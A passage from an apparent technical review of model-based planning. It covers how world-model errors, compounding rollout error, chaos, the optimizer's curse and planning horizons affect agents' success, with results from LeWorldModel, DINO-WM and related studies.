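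Relevance also depends on the task. In a second task on the same grid, the colour shows which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard that ends the episode. Wang and colleagues compared a model with a noisy colour to a model with equal noise in an irrelevant number. Both succeeded 97 percent of the time on the original task. On the new one, the noisy-colour model fell to 82 percent while the other stayed at 97, even though the noisy-colour model had slightly lower total error. They describe this as a reversal of rankings, although the two models were tied on the original task.

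### Accurate models and distant goals

Accuracy can also be a poor guide when only the distance to the goal changes. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, compared three trained versions of the model in TwoRoom, including one with the original team's released weights. The table gives each version's one-step prediction error, as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and its success rate over 50 attempts.

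| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original team's weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Success rose with accuracy for nearby goals, but the least accurate version was by far the best planner for distant ones. Singh writes that choosing by one-step accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. This is not quite right, because the most accurate version came second, though its lead over the original team's weights was too small to rule out chance. Its success rate was still only 20 percent, compared with 54 percent for the least accurate version, or 26 percent compared with 80 with more steps.

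Accuracy itself may not have done the harm. The early version was also the only one that used a single past frame instead of three, and each version was trained only once. The two more accurate versions tended to overshoot. With 50 steps allowed, they finished on average 117 and 123 units from distant goals, while random moves finished 111 units away. Singh suggests that sharper predictions may lead the planner to choose more extreme actions, but did not test this. The goal measure could also be the cause, since Singh's learned scoring rule, described earlier, greatly raised success on distant goals without any change to the model. If the goal measure was the cause here too, better predictions had little chance to help.

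### What competence at many goals requires

In all these cases, the agent can succeed despite some errors in its model because its task is narrow. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, stated in the previous section, instead covers an agent that does well at every goal up to a certain length. It assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible, with fixed probabilities, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always responds the same way to the same goal and history.

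An agent that often fails can still need an accurate model if its goals are long chains of sub-goals. For example, if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 2,001 sub-goals, the theorem's bound implies that the probability of a fifty-fifty event can be estimated from its choices to within 0.05.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of the cart's pushes. The observer gives the cart a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left, then push the door 100 times and see it open at most $k$ times, or turn right, then push it 100 times and see it open more than $k$ times. An ideal cart turns right for every $k$ up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the observer can infer the 70 percent from the value of $k$ at which the cart switches. A less competent cart may switch a little early or late, so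 the estimate has an error.

The observer can construct such bets for every transition in the environment, and the theorem assumes that the agent does well on them. Every transition is therefore relevant, except perhaps a very rare one. But a cart that only makes deliveries never faces a bet about wall colours, so it can remain ignorant of them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent is only good at goals it must meet immediately after its first action. They note that their main theorem shows that information about these probabilities is in the agent's policy, but not that the agent plans with it.

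*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully see, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that they fall short of the best possible success rate by less than half. For agents that do not randomise, goals with just two alternative sequences are enough, a far smaller set than the original theorem used.

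Cifuentes also identifies two ways the conclusion could fail. First, the goals in the proof refer to the real state of the world, even where the agent can't see it. If they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could succeed without knowing the underlying world. Second, the proof for partly hidden environments assumes unlimited time, so an agent moving at random eventually reaches every state. The result might be false when there is a penalty for delay, as there is in most practical tasks, including the cart's delivery.

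### When the goals multiply or change

New goals can quickly expose old errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a map has 1,000 entries, of which 20, scattered at random, are wrong. A delivery that relies on ten entries has about an 82 percent chance of avoiding every error. If ten such deliveries have no entries in common, they rely on 100 entries in total, and the chance that all ten avoid the errors is about 12 percent. Real deliveries share aisles and doors, so the chance would fall more slowly, but each new kind of errand still relies on some entries that no earlier errand has used.

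A change in the environment can have the same effect as a new goal. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable for an agent with one task, because its model can safely specialise in the situations the agent meets. When the environment changes, the agent meets different situations. A change of policy alone may also have this effect. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of MuZero by He and colleagues (2024), which found the learned model accurate on its training trajectories but poor at predicting the results of unfamiliar policies.

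An agent that knows all its future goals can still choose what to leave out of its model, but without that knowledge it can't tell which of its present errors will stay harmless. For example, if the cart's map omitted wall colours to save memory, the cart will have to go and look for the blue panels when somebody orders the box beside them. The failed attempt to estimate relevance in a 12-number grid suggests that judging which errors matter is difficult even for a single known task.

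## How small errors grow over a long plan

A long plan applies the world model many times, so an error too small to matter for one move can still ruin the plan. Suppose a cart's model adds one centimetre of leftward error with every move. After 100 moves, the predicted position is a metre off, and a cart that should pass through a door may hit the frame instead. Errors can also grow much faster than this, or shrink, depending on the model and the system it describes.

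### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value in terms of the model's one-step prediction errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh (2002) and reproduce a short proof. It compares a policy's value in the world, $V$, with its value in the model, $\hat V$. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the model's rewards are correct and only its next-state probabilities are wrong.

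Total variation measures this fault as the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If the cart really skids on 3 percent of its moves and the model predicts 2 percent, the total variation is 0.01. Let $e$ be the largest total variation at any state, and let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the true and the predicted probabilities of the next state from some state $s$. The proof has five steps:

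1. By the Bellman update, each value is a reward plus a discounted average of the next values. The rewards are the same in the model and the world, so they cancel and leave $V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\,(P\cdot V - \hat P\cdot\hat V)$. Here $P\cdot V$ stands for the average of $V$ over the next states, weighted by $P$.
2. Adding and subtracting $\hat P\cdot V$ splits the difference in two. The part $\gamma\,(P-\hat P)\cdot V$ comes from the prediction at this step, and the part $\gamma\,\hat P\cdot(V-\hat V)$ comes from all later steps.
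3. Every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $e$ of the probability from the best state to the worst therefore changes the average by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Let $D$ be the largest value error at any state. An average of value errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so $D \le \gamma e/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$.
5. Collecting the terms in $D$ gives

$$D \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

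One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much a single misplaced outcome can change the value, and the other reflects the number of steps at which one can occur. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each factor is 100, which is also the highest possible value. An error of $e = 0.001$ can then distort the value by up to 9.9 points. With $e = 0.01$, the bound is 99 points, which is practically uninformative because no value can be wrong by more than 100.

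For a plan of $H$ steps without discounting, the same reasoning gives a possible error of $eH(H-1)/2$. With $e = 0.001$, the value of a 100-step plan can be wrong by 4.95 points out of 100, and that of a 200-step plan by 19.9 out of 200. Doubling the plan's length roughly quadruples the possible error.

These figures apply to the value of a single policy, but a planner uses the model to choose among policies. If it chooses the policy with the highest value under the model, its regret can be twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen one's.

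### When the bound is loose

The lemma adds another $e$ of misplaced probability at every step. With $e = 0.01$, the total passes 100 percent after 100 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that is still in the right place, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. For $e = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this share is about 37 percent. (Similar arithmetic comes up with language-model agents, whose slips also accumulate from step to step.) Their bound is

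$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the two bounds compare as follows:

| One-step error $e$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors the original lemma is nearly as good. For large ones it gives impossible figures, while the new bound never exceeds 100.

Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve the new bound without further assumptions, because some pairs of model and world reach it exactly. In one such pair, a machine earns a point per step. It runs forever in the model, but in the world it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Its value is 100 points in the model and about 50.3 in the world.

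The loss is so large here because a breakdown is permanent, so in step 3 of the proof one misplaced outcome can lose the full 100 points. Suppose instead that the cart can always back out of a puddle and carry on, so no two states differ in value by more than two points. The same proof then gives $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which for $e = 0.01$ is about 2 points instead of 99. A mediocre model can therefore be good enough where mistakes are easy to undo.

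Total variation also penalizes small errors in position and speed heavily. If a model puts all of its probability on a position one millimetre from the cart's true position, then $e = 1$ and the lemma allows for nearly total loss. To count small errors less than large ones, the analysis has to measure how far a prediction is from the truth and how later steps change that distance.

### Feeding predictions back into the model

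*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two sources of error in a rollout, which feeds each prediction back into the model. The model is imperfect, and after the first step its input is wrong as well. The paper calls the combined effect the compounding-error problem. The input may even be a state that cannot occur, such as a cart halfway inside a shelf, and a network trained only on real states was given no examples of what should follow. As *Improving Multi-step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (2015) explains, supervised learning usually assumes that training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, but a rollout's own errors change the distribution of later inputs.

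A short recurrence shows how the two sources combine. Let $a$ be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a real state. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two inputs, known as its Lipschitz constant. If the prediction is a distance $d_t$ from the truth after $t$ steps, then

$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_H \le a\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

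For $L = 1$, the bound is $aH$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rate of growth and warns that rollouts can amplify small errors quickly unless the model is contractive ($L < 1$). With a one-step error of one millimetre and 100 steps, $L = 0.9$ keeps the error below one centimetre, $L = 1$ allows ten centimetres, and $L = 1.1$ allows 138 metres. A difference in $L$ that is hard to notice in a single step can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in one-step accuracy.

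In this form of the argument, $L$ is a property of the model, so engineers can influence it. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a variant of LeWorldModel that predicts the next state by multiplying the current state by a matrix and adding a constant, both of which depend on the action. For a given action, any existing error is therefore multiplied by the same matrix in every state, whereas in the original network the amount of stretching varies with the state. They also trained the variant on five-step rollouts, feeding each prediction back in, to match how a planner uses the model.

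The variant's one-step errors were between 1.48 and 2.19 times as large as LeWorldModel's, yet its average success over four simulated tasks was 92.7 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for LeWorldModel. About two thirds of the gain came from a single task, moving a cube with a robot arm, where success rose from 67.3 to 94.0 percent. On Push-T the difference was under one point, well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues also counted the cube episodes that looked promising but then failed, with the predicted cost rising sharply after a new observation. The share of such episodes fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck, but one would expect this drop if better control of compounding error caused the improvement.

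### Predicting several steps at once

A model can avoid using its own faulty predictions as inputs by predicting the distant state directly. Asadi and colleagues trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The eighth function takes the real starting state and a list of eight actions and returns the state after all eight. In their bound for an eight-step rollout of an ordinary one-step model, an error at the first step counts seven times, one at the second counts six times, and so on, for a total of 28. With the multi-step model, each of the seven errors counts once. The multi-step model has the advantage only if its errors grow slowly with the number of steps, since predicting eight steps ahead is usually harder than predicting one.

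They tested the idea on three standard control problems, including cart-pole and a simulated lunar landing, with rollouts of up to eight steps and 100 runs of each. When the agents used the rollouts to estimate values, the multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model. In the lunar landing, planning with either model helped most in the middle of training. At the start the models were too poor to be useful, and by the end the agent's learned values were good enough without them. Training eight functions takes about eight times as much computation as training one, though total running time never doubled.

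Somalwar, Lee and colleagues examined when this extra effort is worthwhile in *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025) and extended the analysis in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026). They studied linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state plus random noise. If the model has the right form and the whole state is observed, the one-step model is more accurate because it has fewer numbers to learn: with two state variables and no actions, it has 4, while separate direct predictors for each of the next 20 steps have 80 in total. Both models' avoidable errors shrink in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of observations $N$ grows, but the multi-step model's error stays larger by a constant factor.

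The order reverses under misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters makes it match the world. Suppose a model predicts the cart's next position from only its present one. It cannot represent whether the cart is moving forwards or backwards, and more data will not fix this. In one such example by Somalwar and colleagues, disturbances in the real system eventually shrink by about 10 percent per step, but the one-step model learned a rate of 1 percent. A 20-step rollout applies this wrong rate 20 times. A direct predictor is also misspecified, but it has less bias because it fits each future step separately.

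The difference can decide whether a controller works. In a simulated system with hidden state and a planning horizon of 20 steps, only the controller that used direct multi-step predictions kept the system stable. A one-step model trained on multi-step errors, a less demanding compromise, ranked between the other two in prediction accuracy but also failed to stabilise it. The proofs cover only linear systems, though one small non-linear simulation showed the same reversal. The one-step model's advantage fades with more data but its bias remains, so direct prediction looks like the safer choice where data are plentiful and part of the state is hidden.

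Another remedy is to shorten rollouts only where the model is poor. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a four-room maze and a model that is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. The agent learns how much model error accumulates from each state and gives long rollouts less weight where the accumulated error is high. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while a version with a fixed rollout length failed to learn because of the bad room. The method needs trials in the world to measure the model's errors.

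### Systems that damp errors and systems that amplify them

None of these remedies can make a system more predictable than it is. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so a forecaster can predict where it ends up even with the wrong starting point. A guide rail along the aisle would similarly correct errors in the cart's sideways position. Without a rail, a cart whose heading is off by one degree ends up 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres and twice that after 200, so the error grows only in proportion to the distance.

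In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $\delta_0$ grows at rate $\lambda$, and the plan can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the prediction remains usable for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round disk. A ball slightly off course hits the disk at a slightly different point and bounces off at a different angle, so it moves further from its predicted path until the next collision. If the ball's position is initially uncertain by the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, twelve collisions multiply that uncertainty by $5^{12}$, or about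 244 million, to give 2.4 centimetres. This is about the size of the disks, so the thirteenth bounce could go almost anywhere.

A camera that locates the ball to within a micrometre would allow useful predictions for about six bounces. Measuring 10,000 times more finely, to the size of an atom, would only about double that. In general, making measurements a thousand times finer adds $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3, predictable bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's starting position much more precisely than an atom's width, so Heninger concludes that the limit of about twelve bounces applies to any intelligence, whatever simulation it uses.

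Model error has much the same effect as measurement error. If the simulation misplaces the ball by a micrometre at the first bounce, the following bounces amplify that error just as they would if the camera had mismeasured the ball's position. Improving the model therefore also extends how far ahead it can predict only logarithmically. A contractive model doesn't avoid the problem, because its predictions for two nearby balls would move together while the real balls move apart, causing large one-step errors.

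Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, list other sources of small errors, such as rounding in the computation, outside forces that the model omits, and the random motion of molecules. Planners can reduce some of these errors, but any that remain will grow. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a further limit, undecidability, which physicists have found in groups of quantum particles and in classical systems such as swirling ocean currents. Even someone who knew the complete present state of such a system could not work out everything about its future.

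### The weather

Weather is the best-known chaotic system that people forecast every day. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that large simulations of the atmosphere predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. They also wrote that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder, as the logarithm in the formula for $T$ would suggest.

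The ten-day figure depends on the measurements and models of its time as well as on the atmosphere, so a better model, whether built from equations or learned from data, could extend it without contradicting chaos theory. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth would then extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and cutting it to a hundredth would extend it by 13.3. The extra days would be valuable to a farmer or a shipping company, but under the same assumption a reliable forecast for a particular day next year would require an initial error about $10^{50}$ times smaller.

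### Predictable averages and controllable systems

Many plans don't depend on the details that chaos makes unpredictable. The owner of an arcade cannot predict the thirteenth bounce of any ball, but can estimate from past games how long an average ball stays in play and set the price accordingly. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that, for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion can be predictable even when the motion itself is not.

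Planners have to check each system before relying on its averages, for two reasons. In some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, so last year's averages may not hold this year. Others can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, so a small initial error may leave a forecaster unsure which averages apply. Even so, some regularities can survive, such as the way energy is distributed among large and small eddies in a turbulent fluid.

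A broader objection to the argument from chaos is that if it ruled out effective planning by a very capable machine, it would also rule out effective planning by humans, who plan successfully all the time. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* sets out a simplified version of the argument: chaos is common, achieving goals requires good predictions, and chaotic systems are unpredictable. The weak premise is that an agent must predict a system well to get what it wants from it.

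Pinball is a counterexample to that premise. Skilled players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and return it to them, so the ball spends little time among the disks. A reader commenting on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* generalises this, arguing that control usually means staying out of situations that would demand brilliant predictions. A planner can do the same by choosing routes on which errors shrink, as the cart would if it took an aisle with a guide rail. However, it has to give up any goal it can reach only by a chaotic route.

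An agent that can't avoid chaos may still be able to steer the system. AI Impacts suggests that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, provided that there is some way to feed a signal into the system. In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader suggests that small interventions can bring even a simulated fluid to a complicated target. Another agrees, but only if the interventions continue, because a chaotic system left alone soon diverges from the plan. The formula for $T$ shows how often the agent must act, since the time between corrections has to be shorter than the time for which its predictions hold. A player who can nudge the ball after every bounce needs a model that is good for only one bounce. Committing to 20 bounces in advance would require measuring the starting position far more finely than the width of an atom.

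## What more computation removes when the model is wrong

Suppose the cart runs 900,000 rollouts through its map instead of 9,000. The larger search may find the turns into the main aisle if the smaller one missed them. But if the map omits the wet patch, every rollout simulates a dry floor, and the cart still earns 70 points instead of 100.

The equation for regret given earlier has three brackets, and extra search acts on the middle one, $\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)$, which is the model's score for the best plan minus its score for the chosen plan. When the search finds a plan with a higher score, this bracket falls by the difference. The last bracket, $\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$, is the amount by which the model overrates the chosen plan. If the new plan is only as good in the world as the old one, the last bracket rises by as much as the middle one falls, and the extra computation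 leaves regret unchanged. If the new plan is worse in the world, regret goes up.

### The optimizer's curse

The chosen plan tends to be overrated even when the model isn't biased towards any plan. Suppose that several plans are equally good in the world, and that the model's score for each contains an independent error that averages zero. The plan with the highest score is then the one whose error raises its score the most. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It also applies to a program that picks the highest-rated of many answers from a language model.

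If the errors $\epsilon_i$ follow a bell curve, a short calculation limits the average overstatement. Let $M$ be the largest of the $N$ errors. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\epsilon_i}\big] = N e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and setting $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$ gives

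$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le s\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the estimated overstatement is about 0.34 for 300 plans and 0.43 for 9,000, slightly above the exact averages of about 0.29 and 0.38. Considering thirty times as many plans therefore adds less than 0.1. Doubling the estimate for 300 plans would take about eight billion plans, so even a small search produces most of the overstatement.

An error that affects all plans equally, like the slow ramp missing from every route on the cart's map, doesn't count towards $s$ because it can't change which plan ranks first.

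The curse leads to disappointment, but it doesn't by itself make a larger search harmful. If the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. If their true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, then the chosen plan's expected advantage over an average plan is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ times its predicted advantage. With $\tau = s = 0.1$, this fraction is one half. The best-looking of 300 plans then has a predicted advantage of about 0.41 and a real one of about 0.20. For the best-looking of 9,000, the figures are 0.54 and 0.27, so the larger search finds a better plan even though it falls further short of its prediction.

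### When the search finds the model's errors

A larger search can produce worse plans when the model's errors are largest where the search moves. Learned models are usually most accurate near their training data, and scores that are far too good tend to lie where training data is sparse. An unrestricted search moves towards the best scores, so it tends to end up in those regions. Researchers describe this as the planner exploiting the model's errors.

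Suppose software drew the cart's map from recordings of the main aisles, guessed the rest, and mistakenly put a few doorways in solid walls. A search of 300 random routes may miss all of these doorways. A search that refines 9,000 routes over thirty rounds is more likely to find a route through one, and it will then select that route because a shortcut through a wall scores better than any real route. In that case, the larger search gives a worse plan than the smaller one.

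Jia and colleagues found this pattern on Metaworld. Their planner scores a plan by the distance between its predicted result and the goal. They compared predicted distances with real ones for three kinds of plan. The recorded demonstration that best matched the task typically ended 0.23 closer to the goal than the model predicted, and the one the model scored best among 100 such demonstrations ended 0.14 closer. The plan the model scored best in an unrestricted search ended 0.29 farther away than predicted. The planner's predictions became more optimistic as it chose from more candidates and moved further from the data.

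### Using a known solution to tell the failures apart

The test that Jia and colleagues use to detect search failures, mentioned earlier, needs tasks with known solutions. They proceed as follows:

1. Take a short run of consecutive actions from a demonstration, usually 30 simulator steps, and replay it in the simulator from the state where it began.
2. Use the result as the goal. The recorded actions now solve the task by construction.
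3. Let the planner search for its own plan without seeing those actions, and execute the plan.
4. If the plan fails, compute the planner's own cost for the recorded actions. If they cost less than every candidate the planner tried, the failure is a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure.

They applied the test to three world models in four simulated environments. On Wall, where an agent must pass through the only door in a wall, they wrote the solutions by hand.

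| Environment | World model | Tasks | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen) | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen) | V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The planners thus failed mostly by search in the two flat, simple environments and entirely by scoring in the two with a robot arm.

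A brute-force check supports these labels. On 64 further Push-T tasks, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of the planner's candidates for each task. The planner's standard output had failed on 20 tasks. At least one of the 900 candidates succeeded on only three of those, the same three that the test had labelled scoring failures. On the other 17, the recorded solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates.

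The Metaworld failures could have come from a bad goal measure or from bad predictions. To find out which, Jia and colleagues applied the same measure to the images that the simulator actually reached. They calculated how often a randomly chosen success scored better than a randomly chosen failure. The figure was 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones, and guessing would give 0.5. The measure worked on real outcomes, so the problem was the predictions.

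The figure is low partly because many of the plans came from the planner, which had selected them for their low predicted cost, so failures with low predicted costs were bound to be common. But the planner makes this selection whenever it runs. The known solution had a typical predicted cost of 0.58, although its real cost was zero, while the planner's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32. In one task, the model predicted that the arm would swing a door open, but in the simulator the door stopped halfway.

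Many of these failures are also less serious than they sound. Full success required both the object and the robot's hand to end within five centimetres of their goal positions, but the hand's position wouldn't matter to someone who only wants the door open. With DINO-WM, the planner placed the object correctly in 80 of the 112 tasks, and both the object and the hand correctly in only 45.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and the planner fixed and stored the weights of the DINO-WM predictor with fewer bits, which made its predictions worse. At full precision, scoring failures made up 22 percent of all failures on 32 tasks. They made up 80 percent at six bits and 91 percent at four bits, where the planner solved none of the tasks. Rounding affected JEPA-WM less, and scoring failures became the majority of its failures only at four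 bits. Engineers may therefore have to diagnose a planner's failures again after compressing the model.

### A search four times as large

If the diagnosis is right, a larger search should help on Push-T and do little on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues tested this by giving the planner four times as many sequences in each round.

The larger search raised success on Push-T from 62 to 70 of the 96 tasks with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, it found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but the real cost fell in only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. Success on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 tasks with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

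This experiment doesn't show that more search made plans worse on average. The best evidence of harm comes from a later analysis of 168 other Metaworld tasks, in which the model chose among recorded demonstrations whose real outcomes were already known. DINO-WM's success rate rose from 45 percent with one demonstration to 54 percent with five, then fell to 50 percent with thirty. On the one-third of tasks where it ranked demonstrations least accurately, success fell from 42 to 32 percent. Jia and colleagues used the same outcomes to select those tasks, so the selection itself accounts for some of the decline.

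Searching less does not fix the problem either. On 28 development tasks in Metaworld, cutting the search to a tenth reduced successes with DINO-WM from 13 to 9. Every failure was still a scoring failure. Even with only 450 imagined sequences, the search found one that the model ranked above the known solution.

Even on Push-T, a larger search was an inefficient way to remove search failures. Across both models, it fixed 16 of the 52 search failures but failed on 9 tasks that the smaller search had solved. Starting the smaller search from recorded demonstrations fixed 36 and also failed on 9 previously solved tasks, without the planner imagining any more sequences than before.

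On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues got the best results without the model, by averaging the 30 best-matching demonstrations and executing the result. If demonstrations scatter at random around a good plan, averaging 30 of them cuts the variance to a thirtieth, though any offset they all share remains. The average succeeded on 127 of the 168 tasks from that later analysis, whereas the model's choice among the same 30 succeeded on 84 or 87. However, the method picks demonstrations using the position where the hand should end, and without that information it succeeded on only 13. On Push-T, where the pusher has to follow a precise path, averaging solved 44 of 96 tasks, while the search that started from demonstrations solved about 80.

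### How far ahead to plan

A planner can also use more computation to look further ahead, but this doesn't always help. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent that estimates its model from limited data can do better in the world if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its real goal, which amounts to a shorter planning horizon. The paper compares the problem to overfitting, because a longer horizon means more policies could be optimal, and a small data set isn't enough to distinguish them reliably. In small, randomly generated problems, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data.

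The simulation lemma from the previous section gives a simple version of this trade-off. Suppose that the agent's real goal looks about $H = 100$ steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, and that the agent plans as if only about $h$ steps mattered, with a discount factor of $1 - 1/h$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Neglecting later rewards can cost the agent up to $H - h$ points. Model error can cost it up to about $2eh^2$, twice the lemma's bound, where $e$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. The total,

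$$(H - h) + 2eh^2,$$

is lowest at about $h = 1/(4e)$. For $e = 0.01$ the best horizon is 25 steps, and for $e = 0.005$ it is 50. Once $e$ is 0.0025 or less, the agent should use the full 100. The guarantee itself is weak, because with $e = 0.01$ the total is still 87.5 points out of 100. But it shows why halving the model error can double the horizon worth planning for, and why an agent with a poor model may pay for a long rollout only to get a worse plan.

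This analysis assumes that a short plan can at least collect the rewards within its reach. A robot that has to match an image of a finished task may get no useful signal until its rollout comes close to the end. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* examines this case. At points along an expert's demonstration, a model predicts the results of the expert's next five control steps and of 100 random alternatives. Each sequence gets a score for how close its predicted states come to a target image from later in the demonstration. A target counts as within range if, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's. The best models had a range of ten steps, while the tasks took between 16 and 53 steps.

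Making the predictor 81 times larger, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters, improved its predictions but left the range at ten steps. All these tests used five-step rollouts, so the result shows only that better prediction didn't help a planner whose rollouts ended long before the target. On a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps away, about 75 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's, but none did when the rollout also covered twenty steps.

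### Perfect predictions and failed plans

In the same paper's test with the simulator as a perfect predictor, the planner scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. It still imagined only five steps ahead and replanned after each step. It succeeded in 92 percent of episodes when targets were five steps away and 41 percent when they were twenty steps away. At twenty steps, planning with a learned model succeeded in 40 percent.

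*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* attributes this to closeness being a poor measure of progress when the plan stops short of the target. To grasp an object, for example, a robot may first have to move its gripper into position, which can increase the distance to the target. A plan that ends during this detour looks worse than one that moves straight toward the target. The cart in the dead-end bay has the same problem, but here a longer rollout can help because it includes what the detour leads to.

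Further experiments gave a learned model an image of the completed task and varied the planning method, with 20 episodes on each of the sixteen tasks. Computation here means the number of simulated steps in each plan, relative to the first row.

| Steps imagined | New observations | Target | Computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | only at the start | completed task | 1× | 23% |
| 5 | after every step | completed task | 1× | 30% |
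| 30 | only at the start | completed task | 6× | 36% |
| 30 | after every step | completed task | about 1× | 47% |
| 30 | after every step | completed task | 6× | 52% |
| 5 | after every step | expert's state 5 steps ahead | 1× | 76% |

Using computation differently helped these planners more than adding computation. Lengthening the rollout from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 30 to 47 percent with almost no extra computation, even though the planner then considered only 17 sequences per round instead of 100. Feedback added seven percentage points with the 5-step rollout and sixteen with the 30-step rollout. But on three tasks where the planner had always failed, considering ten times as many sequences with 5-step rollouts produced no successes in 60 attempts.

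The nearby subgoals in the last row helped most, but they came from an expert who had already completed the same episode, not from computation. The model still contributed, since in an earlier comparison an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in under 1 percent of episodes. In practice, a robot would need another source of subgoals, and the paper leaves finding one as an open problem.

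Better predictions seemed to matter once the rollout was long enough. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, a longer rollout raised success from 17 to 37 percent with the learned model and from 4 to 55 percent with the exact simulator. The two planners used different goal measures, so model error may not account for the whole gap between 37 and 55 percent. Prediction accuracy also can't explain why the learned model did better than the simulator with the short rollout. Long rollouts could do harm when the planner got no feedback from real results. Success at closing a door then fell from 85 to 35 percent when the planner predicted 30 steps ahead instead of 5, as one would expect if errors built up.

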